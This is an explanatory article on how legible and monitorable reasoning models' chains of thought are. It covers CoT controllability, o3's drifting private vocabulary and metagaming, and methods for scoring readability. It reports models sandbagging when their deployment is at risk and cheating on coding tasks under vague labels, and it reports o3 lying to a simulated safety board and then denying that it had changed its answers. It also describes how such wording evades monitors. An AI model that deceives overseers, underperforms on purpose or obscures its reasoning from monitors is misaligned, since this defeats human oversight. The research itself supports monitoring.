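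The frontier models scored between 0.1 and 15.4 percent. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Larger models did somewhat better, but control declined with longer reasoning and with reinforcement learning, during which one 7-billion-parameter model's score fell by more than a factor of ten. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised the scores only slightly.

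OpenAI considered this good news, because a model that cannot keep to lowercase letters may also struggle to disguise a plan. It is less encouraging for anyone who hopes to get plain language by asking for it. The study did not test that request, but a model that fails to follow a simple rule about capital letters is unlikely to reliably define every new term.

Part of the difficulty is how models begin their reasoning. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) found that two open models, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, opened their reasoning with "Okay" almost every time, even when this broke the instruction. Blocking "Okay" and "Alright" as the first word raised Qwen's average compliance from 7.8 to 25.4 percent. Adding an example of compliant reasoning to the prompt raised it to 49 percent. The models could evidently follow many of the instructions when they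 started differently.

Changing the first words helped mainly with instructions to add something or change the style, and much less with instructions to leave something out. Across twelve models, those that were good at adding material and changing style tended to be somewhat worse at leaving things out. If this pattern extends to vocabulary, "define each new term when you first use it" may work better than "do not use undefined terms". Van Deventer and colleagues also found that the ability to add material or change style was mostly associated with better monitorability, while the ability to leave things out was sometimes associated with worse monitorability.

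OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra followed the instruction in 60.9 percent of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. Unlike earlier models, Astra gained control over its reasoning during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning text and is still looking for the cause. In a separate study of how monitorability changes over a model's development, Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase this kind of control.

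Asking Astra for a certain style is therefore more likely to work, but that doesn't mean its reasoning will reveal more. In one test, OpenAI gave models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating and asked them to make their reasoning either easier or harder to monitor. A monitor caught less of Astra's cheating when Astra was asked to make its reasoning harder to monitor, but asking for easier-to-monitor reasoning was no better than making no request. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Astra followed instructions about its reasoning 93 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute also found that Astra used more unclear phrases, although its reasoning was generally understandable. The institute expected some of these phrases, but not all, to make sense with more context.

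### Training for readability in 2026

Developers could instead train a model to follow instructions about its reasoning and then instruct it to write clearly. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) used this kind of training to give a small open model more control over its reasoning, but warns that the resulting reasoning can reveal less to a monitor. OpenAI is working on training methods that would encourage reasoning that can be monitored without rewarding concealment, and acknowledges "real uncertainty" about whether its efforts will succeed.

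Another approach leaves the original reasoning unchanged and has a second model write a readable version. DeepSeek did this for the solutions in its cold-start data, instructing DeepSeek-V3 to stay faithful to R1-Zero's reasoning and add no new steps. This puts no pressure on the reasoning model, as long as developers don't train it on the readable version. But the second model has to interpret the original correctly. Given "this order owes the harbour one morning", it might write a fluent sentence about a late delivery, and someone who saw only that version would have no reason to doubt it.

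## OpenAI's o3: "watchers", "illusions" and "Redwood"

The wording of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, changed in a similar way to the invented "harbour" sentence. As its training went on, o3 began to write "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be checking or grading its work. It also used "illusions", "disclaim" and "marinade" far more than people do, often with no clear meaning. These words became known because OpenAI let Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly pursue their own goals, read o3's unedited reasoning.

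The two organisations described the odd wording in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya tracked some of the words through o3's training in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). Schoen, who works at Apollo and has read an unusual amount of raw model reasoning, discussed several of them in *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an August 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

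### Five tests on successive copies of o3

Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared copies of o3 saved during training, called checkpoints, on five tests of honesty or obedience. The checkpoints came from a stretch of reinforcement learning that was meant to improve the model's abilities. The tasks in this stretch did not include such tests, and OpenAI had not yet given the model any safety training.

| Test | Situation | Does the prompt push a goal? |
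|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking survey | The model answers a survey that will decide what a later version may do, then has to send a copy of its answers to a safety board | No |
| Sandbagging | The model learns that a high score on a quiz will have an unwelcome result, such as the loss of some of its abilities | No |
| Impossible coding task | The model has to fix software in a way that cannot be done, and could submit the work as finished anyway | No |
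| Log falsification | The model records readings above a permitted limit and could falsify the log to avoid a penalty | Yes |
| Prisoner's dilemma | The model plays repeated rounds in which it can cooperate, defect or deceive | Yes |

They chose these five mainly because they were easy to run, so an average across them has no special significance.

The researchers were looking for what they call metagaming, a term from tabletop games for using knowledge that the player has but the character does not. In a language model, it means reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story in the prompt. For example, if a prompt describes a factory with an inspector, a model is metagaming when it reasons about a program that will score the transcript afterwards, even if no such program exists, but not when it reasons about what the inspector will notice.

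During this stretch of training, the share of safety-test responses in which o3 wrote that it was in a safety test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. On tests of ability, that share stayed at zero. Metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, since metagaming rose steadily in the log test while the number of reasoning tokens stayed about the same.

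### Words that came to point outside the story

Early in training, o3 rarely wrote "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator". Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that all three became more common, and that a growing proportion of their uses referred to something outside the scenario. The word "reward" changed in the same way. In the interview, Schoen illustrated the change with paraphrased examples. At first, a "watcher" might be whatever checked the answer to a particular problem in the scenario. Later, the model would write that "watchers" might judge its whole response, even though nothing in the scenario fitted the word.

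The two changes multiply each other:

outside uses per token = (uses per token) × (share of uses that refer outside the story).

As an invented example, suppose "scoreboard" goes from 2 to 20 uses per 100,000 tokens, while the share of uses that refer to outside oversight goes from 10 to 60 percent. Uses with that meaning then rise sixtyfold, from 0.2 to 12 per 100,000 tokens, although a simple word count would rise only tenfold. To measure that share, someone has to decide what each use refers to. According to Schoen, the researchers had a language model do this, so their figures depend on how well that model understood o3.

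The model learned these labels in training, and their meaning shifted as training went on. They are easy to miss because "watcher" and "scoreboard" are used in ways close to their ordinary meanings. A reader who saw "watchers might check" in one transcript would probably understand it roughly and move on. Readers can see the shift only by comparing many transcripts from different stages of training.

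"Disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows" were much easier to find. The researchers compared the frequency of each word in the reasoning with its frequency in ordinary web text from 2017, before language models wrote much of the web. They then looked at the words with the most extreme ratios,

frequency in the chain of thought / frequency in web text.

If "illusions" appears once per million words on the web and once per thousand in the reasoning, its ratio is 1,000 and it goes to the top of the list. If "watchers" appears 5 times per million words on the web and 50 times per million in the reasoning, its ratio is 10. In a transcript about software, many harmless words, such as "sandbox" and "repository", would score higher than "watchers".

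Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that they had to review the text extensively by hand to spot "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". That worked for o3 but will be difficult on much longer transcripts. Schoen told The Cognitive Revolution that in a recent cybersecurity evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, a single attempt by one of Anthropic's models ran to about 100 million tokens. The institute had to use models to pick out the important passages. Those models might pass over a familiar word with an unfamiliar meaning, as a person would.

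### "Illusions", "disclaim" and "marinade"

At first, o3 used the stranger words about as often as they appear in ordinary web text, but they became far more common during its capabilities training. Schoen was surprised that o3 used them even more often per reasoning token on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than on the safety tests. This counts against the idea that o3 used "illusions" mainly to talk about deceiving people, since there is no one to deceive in answering a chemistry question. The mix also varied by task, with o3 writing "illusions" constantly in some tests and favouring "marinade" in others.

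Schoen's informal impression was that the words make a lot of sense about a third of the time and don't the other two thirds. The clear uses of "illusions" are those closest to its English meaning, such as giving the illusion of having passed a test. Schoen pointed out that this may reflect what readers can recognise, because a consistent private meaning far from English would be harder to notice. The word never seemed to mean something wholly unrelated, like "truck", but it also did not reliably signal that the model was hiding something.

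In one transcript of the power-seeking survey, o3 lists upgrades it might ask for and puts "makes illusions" between internet access and a Python environment, as though it were another item. In another excerpt from the same test, the phrase appears in brackets in the middle of a sentence about the "final reward". o3 doesn't explain the phrase in either passage, and a definition that fits one does not obviously fit the other.

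In the worst cases, o3 fell into degenerate repetition. An outside reader of the published sandbagging transcripts counted 114 uses of "marinade", 100 of them in the string "they parted disclaim marinade". Sometimes o3 commented on the repetition as it stopped. Schoen recalled one chain of thought in which o3 wrote that it was going insane, and another in which it wrote that it wanted to get "marinade" out of its brain.

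Transcripts that the researchers released later suggest that o3's odd vocabulary and its repetition arose at different stages of training. Words such as "Myself" and "Redwood" were already common before safety training. Long runs like "disclaim disclaim illusions" were far rarer then than in the finished model, so safety training may have made the repetition worse. That would be awkward for OpenAI, which generally tries to keep its training from shaping the reasoning text. The evidence is limited, though, because the researchers could release only a small number of transcripts.

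Schoen and colleagues hoped to compile a dictionary translating each word, but abandoned the idea because the meanings depended so heavily on context. Asking the model in conversation about a word from its reasoning did not help much, because, Schoen said, it tends to answer as if it had never seen the word. Researchers outside OpenAI cannot examine o3's internal workings because the company has not published the model's weights. OpenAI's open model, GPT-OSS-120B, does not write this way.

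### "Redwood" and remembered tests

Redwood Research studies how to control AI models that might deceive people. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that o3 used "Redwood" in its reasoning for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. Across the five tests, the name appeared more often than "OpenAI", although OpenAI had made the model and Redwood had not written the tests.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reported something similar in GPT-5, which sometimes correctly inferred that it was being evaluated but wrongly attributed the evaluation to other organisations such as Redwood. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are not sure this was a mistake. If "Redwood" had become a general word for a safety test, much as people call any vacuum cleaner a hoover, then "this is a Redwood task" could be true in the model's sense even if Redwood had not made the task.

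If a monitor reads "Redwood" as a name, the word suggests that the model has a false belief about who is testing it, or perhaps that it saw Redwood's data in training. If the monitor reads it as a label, it suggests only that the model has recognised a familiar kind of task. A developer worried about leaked test questions would react very differently to these two interpretations.

o3 often wrote "Redwood" while apparently recalling similar tasks, and these memories were unreliable. In the interview, Schoen described the model announcing in capitals that it had seen this "exact" prompt before, and being completely wrong. It would attribute the power-seeking survey to a known paper on deceptive models, for instance, though Schoen had written the survey in about half a day. At first the researchers worried that o3 had really seen their tests. They now think it recalls things by loose association,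 working through related topics until something seems to fit. "I recall" in the reasoning is therefore not good evidence that the model remembers anything.

Some of the odd words came from the prompt. Schoen meant to write "later deployment" in the survey prompt but typed "layer deployment", and models have discussed the "layer deployment" ever since. The prompt also opened with "[AIDE]", the name of a software framework, which the researchers had copied in to make the setting look realistic. Models confidently gave various expansions of it. A monitor that sees the reasoning without the prompt could easily mistake such words for the model's inventions.

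### "Craft", "vantage" and "Myself"

Some phrases that o3 uses often are closer to English and easier to interpret. "Let's craft" usually appears when the model has finished exploring and is about to write its reply, as in "let's craft message to final", where "final" is the part of the output the user sees. Schoen has found the same phrase in several later generations of OpenAI's models. It may help a monitor tell where deliberation ends.

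The meaning of "vantage" is less settled. In one sandbagging transcript, o3 considered running code despite instructions not to. It wrote that "they" could inspect the "vantage of conversation" and would see that it had executed something. Here the word seems to mean what an observer can see. In the survey transcript, o3 proposed to "inspect vantage of conversation" itself, which sounds more like reviewing its own situation. Both meanings are recognisable extensions of "viewpoint", but "vantage" also appears in the repetitive strings beside "parted" and "overshadow", where neither meaning helps explain it.

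The capitalized word "Myself" may distinguish between two versions of the model. Schoen thinks o3 mostly used it for the particular instance doing the reasoning, as opposed to ChatGPT, which is what every system prompt called the model. The survey transcripts refer to a current "Myself" choosing answers for a future one. In the prisoner's dilemma, Schoen said, the model would reason that its opponent was probably ChatGPT, that ChatGPT would cooperate because of its training on human feedback, and that "Myself" could therefore defect.

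If that is right, a monitor that treats the two names as equivalent could misread a plan. "ChatGPT would admit this" may be a prediction about how the public assistant normally behaves rather than what the model will do now. However, other readers of the transcripts have found that "I" or "we" can often replace "Myself" without changing the meaning. The clearest examples come from the prisoner's dilemma, and the researchers could publish very few of those.

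### One sentence with two readings

The survey transcript shows how this vocabulary can obscure a model's intentions. After o3 submitted its answers, the prompt told it to send the same answers to an "AI Safety Review Board". The board supposedly could not see the originals, and would refuse any upgrades if the answers looked too power-seeking. Almost at once, o3 wrote that this was obviously a disguised test of deception. It searched the files for a grader, even looking for Python code that defined one, and found nothing. After a good deal more reasoning, The Cognitive Revolution reports, it came to this:

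"For training to catch illusions, they want vantage of failing illusions."

A monitor could take this to mean "The developers are building a deception detector and need to see examples of models failing the test, so I should provide one," in which case the model is about to lie. But the sentence could also mean "The developers are training models to avoid deception and want to see deception fail, so I should be honest." It is unclear whether "failing" describes the model or the deception.

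The surrounding text supports the first reading. Just before this, o3 had written that the objective was to have the AI get around the board. It then gave the board different answers, and when the prompt later gave it a chance to admit the change, it claimed the two sets of answers were the same. Schoen also reads the sentence as a reason to supply an example of deception. A monitor with the whole transcript could work this out, but one that must decide before the model acts would have only the earlier context.

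Even on the first reading, o3's motive is unclear. It may have concluded that its developers wanted it to lie, or it may already have been inclined to lie and found a justification. Schoen suspects that models often do something like the second, adjusting their reasoning until it supports whatever training has rewarded. Both would produce the same sentence, and the vocabulary is so vague that a sceptical reader could easily conclude the model was merely confused. Schoen said that going through the transcripts to rule out innocent interpretations took longer than any other step of the anti-scheming study.

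### Whether o3 believed it was being tested

Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not establish whether o3 believed it was being tested when it wrote that it was. Part of the difficulty was that o3 used "evaluation" and "training" more or less interchangeably, as it did "reward", "grade" and "score". In one log test, it described how "the evaluation" might classify its response, and then how "the training environment" might look for certain keywords. The distinction matters to a developer because training changes the model, while an evaluation only measures it. o3 also went back and forth between stated beliefs within a single chain of thought.

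Both versions of the sandbagging test told the model that it was being evaluated. In the first, scoring above a threshold would prevent its deployment, and in the second, scoring below the same threshold would. Over training, o3 came to write much more about being evaluated in the first version, but not in the second. It had something to gain by doing badly only in the first version, so the amount it wrote about evaluation reflected that incentive and can't be read simply as a measure of whether it believed it was being evaluated.

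Schoen and Nitishinskaya also added vectors to o3's internal state, meant to push it towards treating its situation as a test or as real use. If o3 clearly distinguished the two internally and acted on that distinction, pushing in opposite directions should have had opposite effects. The results were mixed, and in some cases both directions removed the misbehaviour. The researchers concluded that "evaluation versus deployment" is probably the wrong concept for this model. Another test was consistent with this. Over this stretch of training, o3 mentioned evaluations much more often, but when shown transcripts afterwards, it did not get significantly better at telling real ones from evaluations.

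Editing the reasoning helped only a little. In the earlier anti-scheming study, adding or deleting statements that the model was in a safety test changed how often it misbehaved, but the rate never went to zero or 100 percent. A chain of thought can contain many considerations, each of which shifts the odds slightly. According to Schoen, the model gave five or more reasons for its behavior in 50 to 60 percent of the sandbagging cases. The researchers learned more by changing the stakes, and found that the model deliberately underperformed when its own deployment or abilities were at risk, but not when the consequence was something else.

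The study uses the broad category of metagaming because a reader can often tell that a passage is about outside oversight without deciding whether the model means a test, a training run or a monitor, or whether the model is right.

Safety training made some of these questions harder to answer. Between the last checkpoint and the released o3, the share of log tests with metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. The metagaming figure would also have fallen if the model had switched to terms that the grader did not recognise. Metagaming fell only slightly in the impossible coding task, from 62.1 to 58.3 percent, and it rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent in the sandbagging test.

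Metagaming appears to be rare in ordinary use. Human reviewers checked automatically flagged passages and confirmed it in about 0.01 percent of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and about 0.03 percent of turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. These are minimum figures because the reviewers did not see passages that the automated step missed.

### Wording in OpenAI's later models

GPT-5 kept some of o3's strange vocabulary and had a new habit of ending sentences with an empty pair of quotation marks where a word should be, so a reader can't tell what is missing. GPT-5.1 may have been plainer, since at least one outside reader found its reasoning less odd and more like that of Anthropic's Claude models.

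Codex 5.3, a later model for programming, sometimes switched to non-Latin scripts in its reasoning. Apollo reported in OpenAI's system card that these scripts made up 0.55 percent of its reasoning tokens, compared with 0.016 percent for GPT-5 and 0.012 percent for a version of GPT-5.2. The foreign words often made sense as replacements for English ones, like the "因为" in DeepSeek's case, and appeared more often when the model was stuck in repetitive loops.

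Like DeepSeek's language reward, this measure does not detect when words have private meanings. A chain of thought full of "watchers", "Redwood" and "vantage" has a non-Latin share of zero.

Users have since complained that GPT-5.6 Sol becomes absorbed in its own terminology on long tasks. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Schoen said that this worried him less than perfectly tidy reasoning would. Odd wording suggests that developers have not trained the text to look good, while tidy reasoning could mean either that the model behaves well or that it has learned to sound as if it does. Schoen acknowledged that the connection is imperfect, since messy text can still conceal a plan, if only by being indecipherable.

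Results for GPT-6 Astra support part of that argument. Its reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, but OpenAI attributes most of the difference to Astra's shorter chains of thought, which are sometimes nearly empty and leave out or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. In three of the tests where Astra did worse, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of similar length.

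Wording played a smaller part. On coding tasks that reward cheating, Astra often described a workaround as "code modularization", whereas Sol more openly called it a way past the constraint. OpenAI judges Astra's language somewhat more ambiguous and less legible, but does not consider this proof that the model was deliberately hiding anything. It attributes most of the monitor's additional errors on short chains of thought in this test to where the monitor drew the line between suspicious and acceptable behaviour. "Code modularization" is a standard programming term, so neither a list of rare words nor a glossary of private ones would have flagged it.

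When an opinion planted in the prompt influenced its answer, Astra also sometimes gave a plausible independent reason for that answer, as the model in the copper pan example did. But its final answers to those questions were more likely than Sol's to mention the opinion, so on this test someone reading only the final answers would have learned more from Astra's than from Sol's.

OpenAI still tracks metagaming by having another model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read the reasoning. Astra showed more of it than Sol on some tests and less on others. In a simulation of employees' coding work, Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognising an evaluation in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. On its own tests, Apollo found such signs in 41.1 percent of Astra's responses and 27.7 percent of GPT-5.5's at the same reasoning effort. All of these figures count only what the models wrote in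 terms a grader could recognise, and people had to read a great deal of o3's reasoning to learn to recognise its terms.

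## Fourteen models graded for readability

o3's transcripts required close reading, which takes too long for comparing many models. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, instead had a language model grade the chains of thought of 14 reasoning models for readability. Some of the worst scores later turned out to reflect a badly configured server. Other researchers have since developed measures that rely less on a grader's opinion.

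### The scores and the server

Jose tested DeepSeek-R1 on the first 100 questions of GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the science test also given to o3. Jose removed the multiple-choice options to make the questions harder and collected three responses to each. GPT-4o then scored each chain of thought for illegibility, with higher scores for text that was harder to follow.

R1-Zero averaged 4.59, R1 4.30 and QwQ, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, 3.78. Smaller models trained on R1's outputs averaged about 3.3. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent final answers. One passage from R1 included "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern". Claude models were noticeably more legible, perhaps because of how Anthropic trained them.

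Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to write reasoning that was harder to read. Legibility also fell as questions got harder, which is a problem for monitoring because people most need to read the reasoning on hard tasks.

R1 scored almost as badly as R1-Zero, which suggested that DeepSeek's readable examples and language reward had hardly helped. This surprised the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, who had usually found R1's reasoning fluent. DeepSeek published R1's weights, so any company can host the model. Jose had used it through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to such companies, and every request had gone to a host called Targon. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), nostalgebraist repeated the test with the same code, questions and grader but a different host, Novita.

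| R1's responses | Targon (Jose's data) | Novita (re-run) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Scored 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Scored 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Novita's R1 was more legible and more accurate, so Targon's was probably the faulty one. The accuracy gap was largest on questions whose three original responses averaged 7 or more for illegibility, where Targon's R1 was wrong 78 percent of the time and Novita's 48 percent. DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, so nobody can now check either against an official version.

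Jose called the re-run "pretty convincing" and agreed that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. The published figures also differ somewhat from the released data. The paper reports that 29.4 percent of R1's chains of thought scored 7 or more, but nostalgebraist could not find a run in the data that produced this number.

The re-run covered only R1. Jose thought the results for Qwen models, the family that includes QwQ, depended less on the host, but was not confident. The link between difficulty and illegibility may also need rechecking, because hard questions usually take longer to answer, so a faulty server is more likely to corrupt the text.

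*What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) reports similar trouble reproducing illegible reasoning in open models, and discusses the limits of using a language model as the judge. Different graders can give the same text quite different scores, and some mark down Chinese words that make sense in context. Jose had also heard that GPT-4o gave some poor scores to text that was legible but hard to follow. An illegibility score may therefore count gibberish, language switches and difficult arguments together.

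### Whether the unreadable text helped

Jose ran two tests of whether models benefited from the illegible parts of their reasoning. The first cut off the reasoning at a legibility threshold and made the model answer from what came before, and accuracy fell by 53 percent. For the second, Jose collected 100 responses to each of 100 questions and checked whether the more legible ones were more often correct. Legibility and correctness had very little correlation overall, although on many individual questions accuracy rose or fell with legibility.

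These results are compatible because the two tests make different comparisons. Cutting the reasoning short compares illegible text with no further text, while resampling compares it with the more legible reasoning that the same model sometimes writes. Suppose a model gets 43 of 100 questions right whether its reasoning is legible or not, but only 20 right if it has to stop early. Its accuracy then falls by about 53 percent in the first test and doesn't change with legibility in the second.

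The 53 percent figure does not show that the strange words carried information, because cutting the text also removes any readable steps that come later and leaves the model with less computation before it answers. A useful control would be to cut legible chains of thought at the same points. If accuracy fell just as far, the loss would have little to do with illegibility. Another control would be to replace the strange passages with plain text of equal length, which would help separate the effect of the words from the effect of the extra computation.

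The resampling test holds the question constant, but it doesn't control which responses turn out illegible. A model might write less legibly when an attempt is going badly, which would make illegible reasoning look harmful, or when it works for longer, which could make illegible reasoning look useful. Another researcher found signs of the length effect in QwQ. When given complete chains of thought to answer from, QwQ did better with the less legible ones, but the advantage disappeared once the researcher controlled for length. An average near zero could also mean that illegible text helps on some questions and hurts on others, as Jose's results for individual questions might suggest.

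Jose's interpretation seems to have changed. While preparing the paper for publication, Jose thought the results supported a version of the view that the strange tokens play no causal part in the reasoning. The published abstract says the results suggest that the illegible portions contribute to performance. After the re-run, Jose argued that illegible reasoning could help a model even if legible reasoning would help it more. That would matter for safety because the model could be using text that people cannot monitor.

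### What a weaker model can do with the text

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* tests legibility by giving one model's reasoning to a weaker model and checking whether it can finish the problem. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They kept only chains of thought that led to a correct answer. They then gave two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, longer and longer portions of each one to continue to an answer.

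The main measure, transfer utility, is the weak models' average accuracy over all the portions:

transfer utility = (1/|X|) Σₓ μ(x),

where μ(x) is the share of problems they solve after reading the first x percent of the reasoning, and X is the set of percentages tested. For example, suppose that weak models solve 20, 40, 60 and 100 percent of problems after reading one quarter, half, three quarters and all of the text. The average is 55 percent. If they solve only 10 percent until the very end and then 100 percent, it is 32.5 percent. The reasoning in the second case gives away the answer without helping the reader to work towards it.

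The table lists the models by transfer utility. A length rank of 1 means the shortest reasoning.

| Model | Transfer utility rank | Length rank | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 1 | 10 | 70% |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 2 | 12 | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3 | 11 | 70% |
| QwQ-32B | 4 | 9 | 51% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 7 | 57% |
| Qwen3-4B | 6 | 7 | 64% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7 | 1 | 49% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 8 | 2 | 53% |
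| GPT-OSS-20B | 9 | 5 | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 10 | 6 | 68% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 4 | 81% |
| Magistral-Small | 12 | 2 | 62% |

Models that wrote more tended to rank higher, but length was not the only factor, since the order stayed fairly similar after the researchers adjusted for it. To check whether weak models were just copying an answer that appeared early in the text, the researchers also left out every portion that already contained the answer, and the rankings were similar.

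R1 and QwQ came third and fourth here, although Jose's grader had rated them among the least legible. The Carnegie Mellon researchers used a different host for R1, Fireworks AI, which may explain part of the difference for that model. They also excluded chains of thought with wrong answers, which might have contained more of the worst text. But the two methods would sometimes disagree even on identical text. A weak model can skip a line of nonsense and use the equation below it, while a grader marks the text down for it. Conversely, GPT-OSS-120B wrote concisely and repeated itself less than any other model, but weak models got little help from its reasoning, perhaps because it skipped steps they needed.

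The researchers also tested whether transfer utility predicts how well a weak model can spot wrong answers by reading the reasoning. In mathematics, the chains of thought that Phi-3-Mini flagged were more often wrong when they came from models with higher transfer utility, with a rank correlation of 0.90 for planted errors and 0.87 for natural ones. On the logic puzzles, higher transfer utility went with fewer false alarms, but the monitor did not catch more of the planted errors. On the science questions, the relationship disappeared after the researchers adjusted for length, perhaps because the small monitors lacked the knowledge to check scientific facts.

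These are correlations across a dozen models, so they do not show that raising a model's transfer utility would make the model easier to monitor. The researchers also did not test human readers.

### Right answers from wrong steps

A grader or a weak reader can find a chain of thought useful even if the model didn't reach its answer that way. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* examines a simpler requirement, that the written steps be a valid way to reach the answer. The researchers trained small models (124 million parameters) on artificial word problems whose quantities and dependencies a program can check exactly.

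In one problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. To find the number of organs in a manatee, the model should add the number of salivary glands to the number of other organs. If it adds the number of manatees instead, its sentence is still grammatical and the total is still correct, but the reasoning is invalid.

The models learned only from valid solutions with up to 15 operations. On problems of that length, nearly all their correct answers came with valid reasoning. On problems with 23 operations, the model in the main experiment answered 58 percent correctly, and 31.6 percent of those correct answers had invalid reasoning. More than half of the invalid cases passed every check on form and arithmetic, and the program found their errors only by comparing the steps with the problem. Many of the rest would be easier to notice because the program could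 not parse them.

The researchers also trained models on damaged reasoning:

- One model learned from reasoning that belonged to unrelated problems. It still answered 82 percent of problems of familiar length correctly, but a model trained to write no reasoning at all managed 88 percent. The irrelevant text evidently gave it no advantage.
- Another learned from reasoning whose first 30 percent of sentences had their tokens in random order. On 15-operation problems it scored 75 percent, compared with 25 percent for the model that wrote no reasoning. The sentences that stayed intact presumably did much of the work, because with everything shuffled the score fell to 5 percent.

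This is a reason to be cautious about Jose's 53 percent figure, since useful and useless text can occur in the same chain of thought and cutting it short removes both. The experiments used tiny models and did not measure faithfulness, so they provide little evidence about how often a frontier model's reasoning is invalid. But they show that the problem can arise without any incentive to hide something.

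Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, looked for the steps that mattered in the reasoning of ordinary language models. Before and after each step, they had the model finish the problem 50 times and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of step a is then

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V is the probability of reaching that answer from the text s so far, and Q is the probability once the model has added the step.

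Two sentences from one geometry solution show how little the wording can reveal. The probability did not change when the model wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup", but it rose from about 52 to 94 percent when the model later wrote "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", because the model had found a sign error.

In the main test, which used a 1.7-billion-parameter model, only 1.8 percent of steps changed the probability by more than ten percentage points. Language models asked to identify these steps from the text did poorly, with even the best scoring about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Training improved the judges, which reached roughly half of that maximum when the final answer was wrong but only 10 to 20 percent of it when the answer was right.

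A necessary step can score zero. Du and colleagues measure how much writing a step changes the probability of the right answer, which is only one sense of importance. If a model multiplying 347 by 86 always writes down the partial product 27,760, writing it leaves that probability unchanged, although the answer depends on it. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2025 study that also suggests many steps have little effect. In that study, 30 to 60 percent of the steps in open models' reasoning had minimal causal impact on their answers to mathematics questions.

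### Familiar words with new meanings

The model in the earlier example uses "rounding error" for every kind of invoice mistake. When a shop charges a customer twice for postage, the model writes, "Order 14 has a rounding error of $4.95, so subtract it." A grader would probably give this sentence full marks. Transfer utility would also be high, because a weak model could subtract $4.95 and get the right total. Resampling might show that the sentence changed the answer, but not that "rounding error" had changed its meaning.

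A program like the one that checked the manatee problem could catch the mistake by comparing the sentence with the order and finding no rounding. But someone would first have to define every quantity formally, which is rarely possible for a long coding task or a plan. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), who proposed scoring legibility and coverage separately, tested their grading prompt on reasoning they had deliberately degraded. This kind of test could include familiar words used in new senses, as long as the grader also saw the facts the words referred to.

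Apart from the work on o3's "watchers", the closest 2026 attempt to measure such changes is Sullivan and Koller's *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*. In one example of this problem, a small model answering a question about a dog's grooming after reinforcement learning wrote about the cost of the dog when it needed the cost of the grooming. The sentence contains no unusual words. A single case like this could also be an ordinary mistake.

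They define language drift as the expected difference between human text and the model's text,

LD(π) = E[ KL( P(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x) ) ],

where P gives the probability that people would write reasoning z and answer y to question x, and π gives the model's. The KL divergence becomes large when the model gives very low probability to things that people do write. Sullivan and Koller prove that supervised fine-tuning keeps this drift below a fixed limit, while rewarding only correct answers sets no limit. A model could put nearly all its probability on the strangest possible reasoning, followed by the right answer, without losing any reward. The proof shows what training allows, not what it usually produces.

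They also prove that limiting drift limits the highest reward a model can reach, and conclude that the most advanced models may have to become harder to monitor. This is less alarming than it sounds, because their definition of drift counts changes in the answers as well as in the reasoning. Suppose people get a question wrong 10 percent of the time and a model writes exactly the reasoning that people would. If the model is wrong once in a thousand attempts, its drift is about 0.37. If it is wrong once in a million, its drift is about 1.06, although its reasoning is the same. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that drift can come entirely from the answers, but reply that on problems people usually get wrong, a model that kept to human reasoning would have to give correct answers after mistaken arguments, so the arguments would no longer mean what they appear to.

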